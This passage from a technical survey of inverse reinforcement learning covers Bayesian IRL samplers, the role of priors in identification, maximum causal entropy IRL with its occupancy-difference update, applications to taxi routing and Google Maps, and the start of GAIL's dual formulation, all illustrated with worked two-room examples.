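Q∗ is the ordinary optimal value from Bellman's equation, without the entropy bonus of a soft-optimal agent. The temperature τ represents how many mistakes the observer expects the agent to make. Transition probabilities also affect the chance of seeing a given trajectory, but they are the same for every reward, so they cancel.

Suppose an observer of the two rooms considers only two rewards. Either the person likes staying in the warm room, r = (0,0,1,0), or likes staying in the cold one, r = (1,0,0,0). The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, and τ is 1.

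Under the first reward, Q∗ is (1/2, 1, 2, 1/2), as before. Under the second, staying in the cold room for ever gives V∗(1) = 2. The warm room is one period away from the cold room, so its value is half as much, V∗(2) = 1. The four values of Q∗ are then 1 + ½·2 = 2, ½·1 = 1/2, ½·1 = 1/2 and ½·2 = 1.

| State and action | Q∗, likes staying in 2 | Probability | Q∗, likes staying in 1 | Probability |
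|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 1/2 | 0.378 | 2 | 0.818 |
| (1, switch) | 1 | 0.622 | 1/2 | 0.182 |
| (2, stay) | 2 | 0.818 | 1/2 | 0.378 |
| (2, switch) | 1/2 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.622 |

The person starts in the cold room and switches. The posterior probability of the first reward is then 0.622/(0.622 + 0.182) = 0.77. Next the person stays in the warm room, which multiplies the odds by 0.818/0.378 and raises the probability to 0.88.

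After both observations, the odds in favour of the first reward are e², or about 7.4 to 1. An action that is better than its alternative by m has probability 1/(1+e^(−m)), one that is worse by m has probability 1/(1+e^m), and the ratio of these probabilities is e^m. The observed actions are better by 1/2 and 3/2 under the first reward and worse by 3/2 and 1/2 under the second, which gives odds of e^(1/2) × e^(3/2). At other temperatures the odds are e^(2/τ). After the same two actions, an observer who expects few mistakes and sets τ = 1/2 would be 98 percent sure of the first reward, while one who sets τ = 4 would be 62 percent sure.

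The reward is harder to infer when the person waits three periods before moving. After the three waits, the switch and one period in the warm room, the probability of the first reward is 0.42. A second period in the warm room raises it to 0.61.

### Why each step needs a plan

With more than a few candidate rewards, p(D) becomes hard to compute, because it is an average of the likelihood over all of them. Ramachandran and Amir avoid it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) sets out the rule. From the current reward r₁, the walk picks a random neighbour r₂ and moves there with probability

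min(1, p(D|r₂)p(r₂) / p(D|r₁)p(r₁)).

If the two rewards in the example are each other's only neighbours, the walk leaves "likes staying in 2" with probability e^(−2) = 0.135 at each step and always leaves "likes staying in 1". In the long run it spends 1/1.135 = 88 percent of its steps at "likes staying in 2", which matches that reward's posterior probability.

Each proposed step requires the likelihood of a new reward, which depends on Q∗. Suppose a step doubles the reward for staying in the warm room. The rewards in the cold room don't change, but the values of both actions there double, so the probability of switching rises from 0.62 to 0.73. A reward affects the value of every state from which the agent might reach it, so even the probability of a single recorded action depends on the solution of the whole forward problem. According to Rawat and Rust, one round of value iteration takes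 on the order of |A||S|² operations, and one evaluation step of policy iteration takes on the order of |S|³.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. Until the optimal policy changes, Q∗ is a linear function of the reward. When it changes, a few rounds of policy iteration from the old policy usually find the new one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the walk takes on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the posterior, where N is the number of states. The proof requires rewards no larger than the order of 1/N. They argue that this restriction is harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards, but at a fixed temperature, smaller rewards also imply a more random agent.

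The savings were not enough for large problems. Chan and van der Schaar point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that solving one forward problem with a deep neural network can take hours, and MCMC would repeat this thousands of times.

### What the data leave to the prior

The shaped reward r′ = (0, 1/2, 1/2, −1) gives every action the same probability as r = (0, 0, 1, 0) does, because shaping shifts both Q-values in a state equally. If r is three times as probable as r′ under the prior, it is still three times as probable under the posterior, even after a million observations.

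Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general rule that updating on any dataset leaves the distribution of λ given φ unchanged, where φ stands for everything that affects the distribution of the data and λ for the remaining unknowns. One of his examples is a survey in which 36 of 787 HIV test results were missing. If the prior on the share of positives among the missing results is uniform, the posterior is also uniform, however many people take part.

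In the two-room example, φ consists of the two differences in Q∗, and λ consists of the two state values. Suppose each of the four rewards has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true reward is (0,0,1,0). Unlimited data fix the differences at 1/2 and 3/2. The posterior mean is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), which is the shortest reward vector with those differences. The posterior mean would be the same if the true reward were r′.

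The posterior also shows how uncertain this estimate is. If the door jams, the person's choice depends on how much more they like pushing it than sitting still. The posterior on that difference has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.45, and more data from the original rooms cannot narrow it. The economist who wrongly anchored on "stay" estimated the same difference as exactly 1.

An anchor is equivalent to a prior that is certain about one reward in each state. Gustafson studied a compromise in which the prior gives an assumption some probability of being exactly true. In the HIV example, the assumption was that missing results are as likely to be positive as the observed ones. Giving this assumption a probability of 1/2 reduced the typical error by 16 percent when it held half the time, and increased the error by 12 percent when it never held. The data can change the probability of such an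 assumption but can never establish whether it is true.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of the rewards. A Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. A beta prior suits problems where a few goal states have high rewards. For adventure games they used a prior that links neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked rarely changes the value of picking up treasure.

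Rewards that are independent in the prior can become dependent in the posterior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations from an expert on a nine-cell grid who heads for a corner where the episode ends. The expert may want the corner's reward or may want to escape negative rewards in other cells. In the posterior, the corner's reward can therefore be negative only if other cells' rewards are negative too.

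When the data can't distinguish between several rewards, an observer can report all of them instead of letting the prior favour some. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026), an econometrics paper, puts a prior only on the choice probabilities, which the data can determine. Each draw from the posterior over these probabilities gives the set of parameters compatible with it. If many of these sets are empty, the behavioural model is probably wrong.

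### The margin method as a posterior mode

Ramachandran and Amir state that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's combination of margin and sparsity is equivalent to choosing the posterior mode, or most probable reward, under a Laplace prior. They print no proof, but taking logarithms shows the connection. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/b), where b is its scale, so up to a constant the logarithm of the posterior is

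log p(D|r) − (1/b) Σ|r|.

If the likelihood is proportional to exp(total margin/τ), maximising this expression is the same as maximising the total margin minus (τ/b) Σ|r|. Ng and Russell's sparsity weight is then τ/b, the temperature divided by the scale of the prior.

The Boltzmann likelihood matches this only approximately. With two actions and a margin m, the log-probability of the better action is −log(1+e^(−m/τ)), which is nearly linear for small m but flattens as m grows. For the two rooms with τ = 1, b = 4/3 and one observation of the optimal action in each state, the mode is (0, 0, 0.41, 0). Like the margin method's answer, it rewards only staying in the warm room, but finding it requires no fixed limit on the rewards.

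Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) extended the correspondence by allowing other likelihoods. Maximum margin planning without its loss term finds the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior. The maximum entropy method finds it under a uniform prior, as does the version of Ng and Russell's method that uses sampled trajectories.

Choi and Kim also argue that the posterior mode is a better estimate than the mean. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean has the smallest expected loss, using the linearity argument that Lazzati and Metelli later applied to centroids. In Choi and Kim's counterexample, a chain of five states, the observer sees the optimal action in every state, yet the mean reward makes a different action optimal in one of them. This can happen only because the likelihood assigns some probability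 to suboptimal actions. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so if the posterior contained only such rewards, their mean would also make that policy optimal.

On grids of 24 by 24 cells with 36 features, the policy from the posterior mode lost 0.16 in value, while the policy from the posterior mean lost 2.21 under the same Gaussian prior. With 144 features, the losses were 0.45 and 0.54. The mean's policy is optimal on average when the prior and likelihood are correct, so the large gap with 36 features suggests either that the likelihood did not fit the expert or that the random walk had not run long enough.

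### The branching objection

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues objected that the Boltzmann likelihood favours paths with fewer branches. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between road 3 and a street that later forks into roads 1 and 2. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either option at each junction, so road 3 has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If the roads branch differently at B, the probabilities change on the way back.

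The best path may not be the most probable. If road 3 is worse than the others by 1/2, then at τ = 1 the driver takes it with probability 0.38, compared with 0.31 for each of the better roads. The bias also affects the inferred reward. An observer who sees drivers use all three roads equally often would conclude that roads 1 and 2 are better than road 3 by log 2 (about 0.69).

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) attributes the bias to the action-based model computing each action's probability locally. The maximum entropy model instead compares whole paths and gives equally good ones the same probability. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 percent for the action-based model. The models differed more in the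 probabilities they gave to the actual trips. The average log-probability was −6.85 for the maximum entropy model and −7.91 for the action-based model, so a typical trip was almost three times as probable under the maximum entropy model.

Comparing whole paths introduces its own bias, towards actions that lead to more paths. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives an example with three first actions, one of which leads to twice as many paths as each of the others. When rewards hardly matter, the path-based model gives that action a probability of 1/2, while a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action a third of the time. When rewards matter a great deal and two of the actions are equally good, the path-based model still gives 2/3 to the one with more good continuations and 1/3 to the other. If a map listed two lanes of one road as separate roads, the model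 would therefore predict that drivers take that road more often.

The appropriate model depends on how the agent chooses. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) concludes that the task determines whether to match the optimal policy or the distribution over paths. The Boltzmann likelihood seems more natural for a driver who decides at each junction, and the path-based likelihood for a driver who compares complete routes before leaving. The objection also applies only to the likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) note that the Bayesian framework accepts any model of the expert, including models of irrational behaviour.

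### Working backwards from Q-values

Computing Q∗ from a reward requires planning, but computing the reward from Q∗ takes one step:

r(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max over b of Q∗(s′,b).

For Q∗ = (1/2, 1, 2, 1/2), the formula gives ½ − ½·1 = 0, 1 − ½·2 = 0, 2 − ½·2 = 1 and ½ − ½·1 = 0, so it recovers the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 0). A sampler can therefore propose Q-values, use them directly in the likelihood, and compute the reward only to evaluate the prior.

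Chan and van der Schaar's method AVRIL uses part of this idea. One neural network represents a distribution over rewards, another represents Q∗, and a penalty keeps the two roughly consistent with Bellman's equation. But AVRIL learns only one estimate of Q∗, which makes its distribution over rewards too narrow.

ValueWalk, from Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper, samples Q-values directly by MCMC. It corrects the prior for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values, and uses gradients to propose distant but plausible steps. On a grid of 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk and 18 seconds for a version of PolicyWalk that also used gradients. On the nine-cell grid, the two approaches gave statistically indistinguishable posteriors. ValueWalk was still slow on harder problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on simulated control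 tasks where AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead first infers a distribution over policies from the demonstrations, then derives the distribution over rewards from it. The rewards include how much each agent cares about the others.

In 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still described Bayesian IRL as limited to relatively simple environments. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) later applied it to Atari games in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using only the pixels on the screen. Their method, QVIRL, replaces the random walk with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution until it approximates the posterior. A neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between them.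 The maximum of several normally distributed Q-values is not normal, so QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation to obtain a normal distribution over rewards.

They tested the accuracy of the posterior on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations on each. A 90 percent credible interval should contain the true reward 90 percent of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90 percent of the time, ValueWalk's 89 percent and AVRIL's only 52 percent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, the policies for the mean rewards scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL. The simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational with the temperature the methods assumed, so the test does not show how accurate the intervals would be with human demonstrations.

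On Atari, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders after 20 demonstrations of each game. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty, scored 20.0 and 740. Nobody has a true posterior for these games, so it is unknown whether QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate there.

The uncertainty is useful for deciding what to observe next. In the Lunar Lander simulation, Bajgar and colleagues let QVIRL choose the situations in which the expert would give further demonstrations, and it learned substantially faster than with randomly chosen situations. On the small grids, its choices were nearly as informative as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

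## Maximum entropy and the update by difference of occupancies, 2008 to 2016

Bayesian IRL relies on a prior to choose between rewards that explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature expectations. Many policies usually match them, so the method selects the most random one. This choice leads to the soft-optimal agent as a model of behaviour and to a simple procedure for correcting an estimated reward.

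### The most random policy that fits

Suppose an observer of the two rooms records only the discounted share of time a person spends staying in the warm room, and this share is 0.260. Policies that behave very differently produce the same share.

| Policy | Occupancy measure | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Often lingers in the cold room, never leaves the warm one | (0.481, 0.260, 0.260, 0) | 0.48 |
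| Leaves the cold room at once, often leaves the warm one | (0, 0.580, 0.260, 0.160) | 0.28 |
| Varies in both rooms | (0.278, 0.394, 0.260, 0.067) | 0.62 |

The entropy of a single choice is −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the options. It is 0 for a certain choice and log 2, or 0.69, for a coin flip. Causal entropy averages this over the states the policy visits:

H = −Σ d(s,a) log π(a|s).

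The policy in the third row has the maximum causal entropy among policies with a share of 0.260. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1957 for using the distribution that fits the known facts with as few further assumptions as possible. The policy in the first row implies that the person never leaves the warm room, which nothing in the record supports.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gave a second justification. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible actions before each one happens and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the action that occurred. Using the maximum causal entropy policy's probabilities gives the forecaster the smallest worst-case penalty over all behaviour with the recorded feature expectations.

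### Multipliers as reward weights

The task is to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E, where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and the expert. The standard technique attaches a price θ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and maximises

H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

With the right multipliers θ, the maximising policy satisfies the constraints. The term θ·μ_E is the same for every policy, and θ·μ(π) is the expected return under the reward r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). For a given θ, the best policy therefore maximises expected return plus entropy, which makes it soft-optimal by definition. The multipliers, introduced to enforce the constraints, thus act as reward weights.

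The form of the policy follows from considering one state at a time. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows. In state s, the agent picks probabilities to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) must be the same for every action. Call this number V(s). Then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and because the probabilities sum to one,

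V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)).

Rust derived these same equations from Gumbel shocks, with τ = 1. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed that maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's nested fixed point algorithm are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

The policy in the third row of the table is the soft-optimal policy for r = (0, 0, 1, 0), so the multiplier on the single recorded feature is 1. The observer recovers the true reward here only by assuming from the start that nothing except staying in the warm room could be rewarding.

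### Random transitions and the 2010 correction

When each action has only one possible outcome, the 2008 paper gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this is identical to the causal version for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. When outcomes are random, the 2008 paper multiplies the exponential by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. It presents this as an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

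*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how the approximation fails. A traveller can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path gets a weight of e¹ = 2.72, the successful shortcut ½e¹ = 1.36, and the failed shortcut ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The model therefore predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut a third of the time, although its expected return is −49.5. If a successful shortcut also saved effort worth 2, the prediction would rise to 79 percent.

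The two versions differ in how they value an action with several possible outcomes:

- the 2008 version uses r(s,a) + log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)),
- the 2010 version uses r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The first expression averages exponentials, so the best outcome dominates. It gives the shortcut a value of 1 − log 2 = 0.31, as if the traveller could guarantee the good outcome by giving up 0.69 in reward. The second is the ordinary average, −49.5, which makes the probability of taking the shortcut negligible.

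The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose the observed travellers never take the shortcut. An observer using the 2008 formula cannot explain this by assigning a lower reward to the bad outcome, since that outcome already has almost no weight. The observer would have to conclude that the travellers dislike the shortcut even when it succeeds.

The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition term "bonus entropy" and notes that removing it stops the policy from seeking out highly random states. Causal entropy keeps only the action term. It is called "causal" because each action may depend on past and current states but not on future ones.

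### Observed minus predicted

It remains to find the right multipliers. One way is to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, with later actions discounted:

L(θ) = E[ log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + γ² log π(a₂|s₂) + … ],

where the average is over the expert's trajectories. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), each term is on average r(s_t,a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). The values cancel along the trajectory as they do in potential shaping, which leaves

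L(θ) = θ·μ_E − V(s₀).

Increasing a weight in θ slightly changes the first term in proportion to the expert's total for that feature. V(s₀) is the largest achievable sum of return and entropy. The policy is already at this maximum, so its own adjustment has no first-order effect, and V(s₀) changes only in proportion to the policy's total for the feature. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(π_θ),

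the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If drivers brake more often than the current reward predicts, the weight on braking goes up.

V(s₀) is a maximum over policies of functions that are linear in θ, so V(s₀) is convex and L is concave. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so small steps along the gradient cannot get stuck at a poor estimate. The cancellation also requires the recorded transitions to occur at the rates given by P, which is only approximately true of a small sample, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out.

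With one feature for each state-action pair, each weight is that pair's reward. Multiplying by (1−γ) turns the feature expectations into occupancy measures, and the gradient becomes d_E − d_r, where d_E is the observed occupancy measure and d_r is the one expected under the current reward r.

1. **Backward pass.** Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward and compute the policy π.
2. **Forward pass.** Start from the start distribution, apply π and P step by step, and add up the discounted frequencies to get d_r.
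3. **Update.** Replace r by r + α(d_E − d_r), where α is a small step size.

The loop ends when observed and predicted occupancies agree closely enough. The algorithm counts the observed occupancies from the recordings once, but recomputes the predicted ones with a backward and forward pass for every update.

The entropy problem is generally not convex in the policy, but it becomes convex when written in terms of the occupancy measure d, because the constraints are linear and the entropy is concave. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to extend the method to large populations whose members respond to one another's average behaviour. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the paper proves properties of the dual problem that justify gradient descent with a constant step size.

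### A run in the two rooms

The expert is the soft-optimal person with reward (0, 0, 1, 0), who stays with probability 0.414 in the cold room and 0.794 in the warm one. The expert's occupancy measure is d_E = (0.278, 0.394, 0.260, 0.067). The observer knows d_E exactly and starts from a reward of zero.

In the first backward pass, every action is equally good, so the predicted person chooses each action with equal probability in both rooms. With a step size of 1, the first two rounds and the limit are as follows.

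| Estimated reward | Predicted occupancy | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125) | (−0.097, 0.019, 0.135, −0.058) |
| (−0.097, 0.019, 0.135, −0.058) | (0.336, 0.392, 0.152, 0.120) | (−0.057, 0.002, 0.108, −0.053) |
| (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4) | (0.278, 0.394, 0.260, 0.067) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The first update raises the reward most for staying in the warm room, because the person does this far more than a random agent would. It also raises the reward for walking in, although the person is indifferent to that. Later updates reverse the increase for walking in, because the growing reward for staying in the warm room already explains why the person goes there.

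The limit is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential Φ(1) = 0.4 and Φ(2) = 0.6, which adds (−0.2, −0.1, −0.3, −0.4). Magnac and Thesmar showed that every reward that reproduces a softmax policy exactly differs from the true one by shaping, so the algorithm had to converge to a reward in this family, and its starting point determines which one.

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the observed and predicted occupancies have the same inner product with any shaping term. Each update follows the difference between these occupancies, so it is perpendicular to every shaping term and cannot move the estimate in those directions. An estimate that starts at zero therefore stays perpendicular to them. Only one reward vector in the family is perpendicular to all shaping terms, and it is also the shortest, which is why the posterior mean under independent normal priors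 gave the same four numbers.

The answer depends on the initial guess. An observer who begins with (0, 1, 0, 0), guessing that the person enjoys walking into the warm room, ends at (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, −0.6). Both estimates predict the person's behaviour in the two rooms perfectly. But if the door jams, the first observer predicts that the person will push it 52 percent of the time, and the second predicts 60 percent. The true figure is 50 percent. The initial guess acts as a prior here, although the method does not explicitly use one.

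### An expert who makes no mistakes

Now let the expert be the optimal person, with occupancy B = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so its predicted frequency of staying in the cold room is always above zero, while the expert's observed frequency is zero. The difference never vanishes, so the rewards grow without limit. The agent leaves the cold room with probability 0.586 under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and 0.993 under (0, 0, 10, 0). Each further increase improves the fit, so no finite reward is best.

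Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy gives every action some probability, and noted that one can drop this assumption by requiring the features to match only within a small tolerance. In the update, the tolerance becomes a penalty on large weights. If the observer subtracts 0.05 times the squared length of r from the scaled likelihood, the estimate for B settles at about (−0.9, 0.2, 1.2, −0.5), and the predicted person leaves the cold room about five times out of six. A weaker penalty would give larger rewards and a more decisive predicted person, so the size of the estimate reflects the penalty rather than the strength of the preference.

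Small samples cause the same problem even when the expert makes mistakes. The soft-optimal person rarely leaves the warm room, so a few short recordings may never show them leaving. The unpenalised method would then infer an unlimited dislike of leaving.

Noisy experts are easier to handle, provided there are enough data. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstrations of hovering in which random errors disturbed an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost has an optimal controller whose features match those of the noisy flights. Maximum causal entropy learned a cost whose optimal controller performed better than the demonstrations under the true cost. When the cost is quadratic, as it was here, this controller is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrations.

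### Taxis in Pittsburgh

The taxi study in the 2008 paper was, to its authors' knowledge, the largest application of IRL at the time. The researchers collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per possible move between segments. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the rest.

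Each trip ends at a different place, so each is a slightly different MDP. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that drivers' preferences do not depend on their destination, which allows a single set of weights for all trips. The 22 features counted miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, as well as turns by direction. To save computation, the model included only a limited class of reasonably good paths.

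The maximum entropy model matched at least 90 percent of the distance on 53.0 percent of the test routes, compared with 50.4 percent for the action-based Boltzmann model, 46.6 percent for maximum margin planning and 43.1 percent for choosing the fastest route. The learned weights are easy to interpret when converted into driving time. For example, each additional road segment counts as 1.4 extra seconds regardless of its length, which penalises routes made up of many short streets.

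The researchers also used the model to guess where a driver was heading. Given the first part of a trip, Bayes' rule assigns higher probability to destinations for which that part is an efficient start, so a driver who heads west is probably not going to the east side of town.

### Neural rewards and sampled trajectories

A weighted sum of 22 features is too simple for many tasks. The update extends to any reward r_θ(s,a) that changes smoothly with its parameters, including a neural network:

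∇L(θ) = Σ d_E(s,a) ∇r_θ(s,a) − Σ d_r(s,a) ∇r_θ(s,a), up to the scaling factor.

The difference between observed and predicted occupancy at each state-action pair is the error signal for training the network. The likelihood is no longer concave in θ, and the original entropy argument no longer applies, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method still works well in practice.

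The forward pass is a greater obstacle. A robot arm has continuous joint angles and speeds, and nobody can list its states or write down exactly how it moves when it touches an object. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. They used the trajectory form of the model, with a cost c in place of a reward:

p(trajectory) = exp(−c(trajectory)) / Z.

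Z is the total of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories, which is impossible to compute here. The method instead uses importance sampling, in which the robot samples trajectories from a controller with known probability density q and each trajectory gets weight exp(−c)/q. If the controller produces a trajectory twice as often as the current cost warrants, that trajectory counts half as much. The weighted average over the samples estimates the predicted side of the gradient.

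The estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces trajectories that are good under the current cost. Earlier methods sampled uniformly or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues alternated between the two problems:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add its trajectories to the pool of samples.
2. Update the cost network, lowering the cost of demonstrated trajectories and raising that of the weighted samples.
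3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, without letting it change too quickly.

The earlier algorithms solved the whole forward problem before each update of the reward. Here the algorithm takes only one step towards solving it between updates, and needs no prior model of how the robot moves. It produces both a cost function and a controller that can perform the task.

When Finn and colleagues used small batches, they had to add the demonstrations to the pool of samples. Otherwise the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the estimate of Z, and the objective often became unbounded. They also showed that leaving out the importance weights, as some earlier work had suggested, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and fails to recover good costs.

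They tested the method in simulation, where it outperformed earlier methods, and on a real robot, which learned tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. The robot learned directly from human demonstrations, without handwritten cost features. A flexible network can fit the demonstrations in even more ways than a weighted sum can, so they added two forms of regularisation to favour simpler costs. They acknowledged that the learned cost may not be good everywhere when the task is complex and demonstrations are few, and recommended keeping the learned controller in that case.

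### Route preferences in Google Maps

Road networks have known transitions, so exact planning remains possible, but their size makes it difficult. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the occupancy-difference update to a worldwide road graph with 200 million states. It used 110 million demonstration trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each.

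The reward had two parts. The first was the output of a small neural network that took in properties such as predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and road surface. The second was an adjustable number for each of about 360 million connections between road segments, with a penalty that kept most of these numbers near zero. Apart from the penalty, each number was updated as in the two-room example, rising if more drivers used the connection than the model predicted.

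A practical reason to learn rewards rather than a policy was that a single reward per connection serves all destinations, whereas a policy must specify what to do on every road for each destination. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

The maximum entropy model could become unstable on this graph because the trips have no fixed length and no discounting. The model adds up the weights of all paths to the destination, including paths with detours and loops. Longer paths each have less weight, but there are more of them. If a driver had two ways to continue after every segment and each segment had a reward above −log 2, the total weight of the longer paths would keep growing and the model would predict that the driver never arrives. The researchers observed this kind of instability in training when rewards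 came close to zero, and controlled it by choosing settings carefully.

They also introduced receding horizon inverse planning, a compromise between behavioural models. The simulated driver chooses probabilistically among all paths for the first H steps and takes the single best path after that. The method is equivalent to maximum margin planning when H = 0, the Boltzmann-rational model when H = 1, and the maximum entropy model when H is unlimited. In their tests, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with maximum entropy.

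The table shows how often the predicted driving route matched the actual one exactly in nine test cities. A hand-tuned baseline, which combines travel time with penalties for things like U-turns, predicted the exact route 42.7 percent of the time.

| Behavioural model | Weighted sum of features | Network plus one number per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 49.9% |
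| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward added four to five percentage points under every model, while the three models with some randomness differed by less than half a point. The Boltzmann model's branching problem had little effect on these predictions, although it seemed serious on a map with three roads.

Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8 percent with the hand-tuned baseline to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent. The often-quoted gain of 24 percent is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine cities only, because worldwide data were not available. The final training run took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

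Some of the 360 million numbers compensate for errors in the map rather than represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers use the road. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. This improves the recommended routes, but it does not mean that drivers prefer roads with gates.

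## Matching the occupancy measure directly, 2016 to 2026

Maximum entropy IRL stops when the predicted occupancy measure equals the observed one, so a reward may not be needed if the goal is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, and showed how to compute it directly.

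### The reward as a dual variable

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, their version of IRL chooses the r that maximises

r·d_E − max over π of [ r·d_π + H(π) ] − ψ(r).

Here d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and of a policy π, H is the causal entropy, and ψ is a regulariser, a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then turns the chosen reward into a policy. They proved that the same policy maximises

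H(π) − ψ∗(d_E − d_π), where ψ∗(x) = max over r of [ r·x − ψ(r) ].

The proof swaps the order of two optimisations. IRL minimises r·(d_E − d_π) − H(π) − ψ(r) over policies, then maximises the result over rewards. The expression is concave in r and convex in d_π, and the occupancy measures form a polytope, so the other order gives the same answer. For a fixed policy, maximising over rewards turns the terms containing r into ψ∗(d_E − d_π), which leaves only a minimisation over policies.

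Without a regulariser, ψ∗ is infinite unless the two occupancy measures are equal, because scaling up the reward can magnify any difference without limit. The problem is then the earlier entropy problem with one constraint for each state-action pair, and the rewards are the constraints' multipliers, or dual variables. The update r + α(d_E − d_r) is dual ascent, a standard method that takes a lot of computation here because every step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

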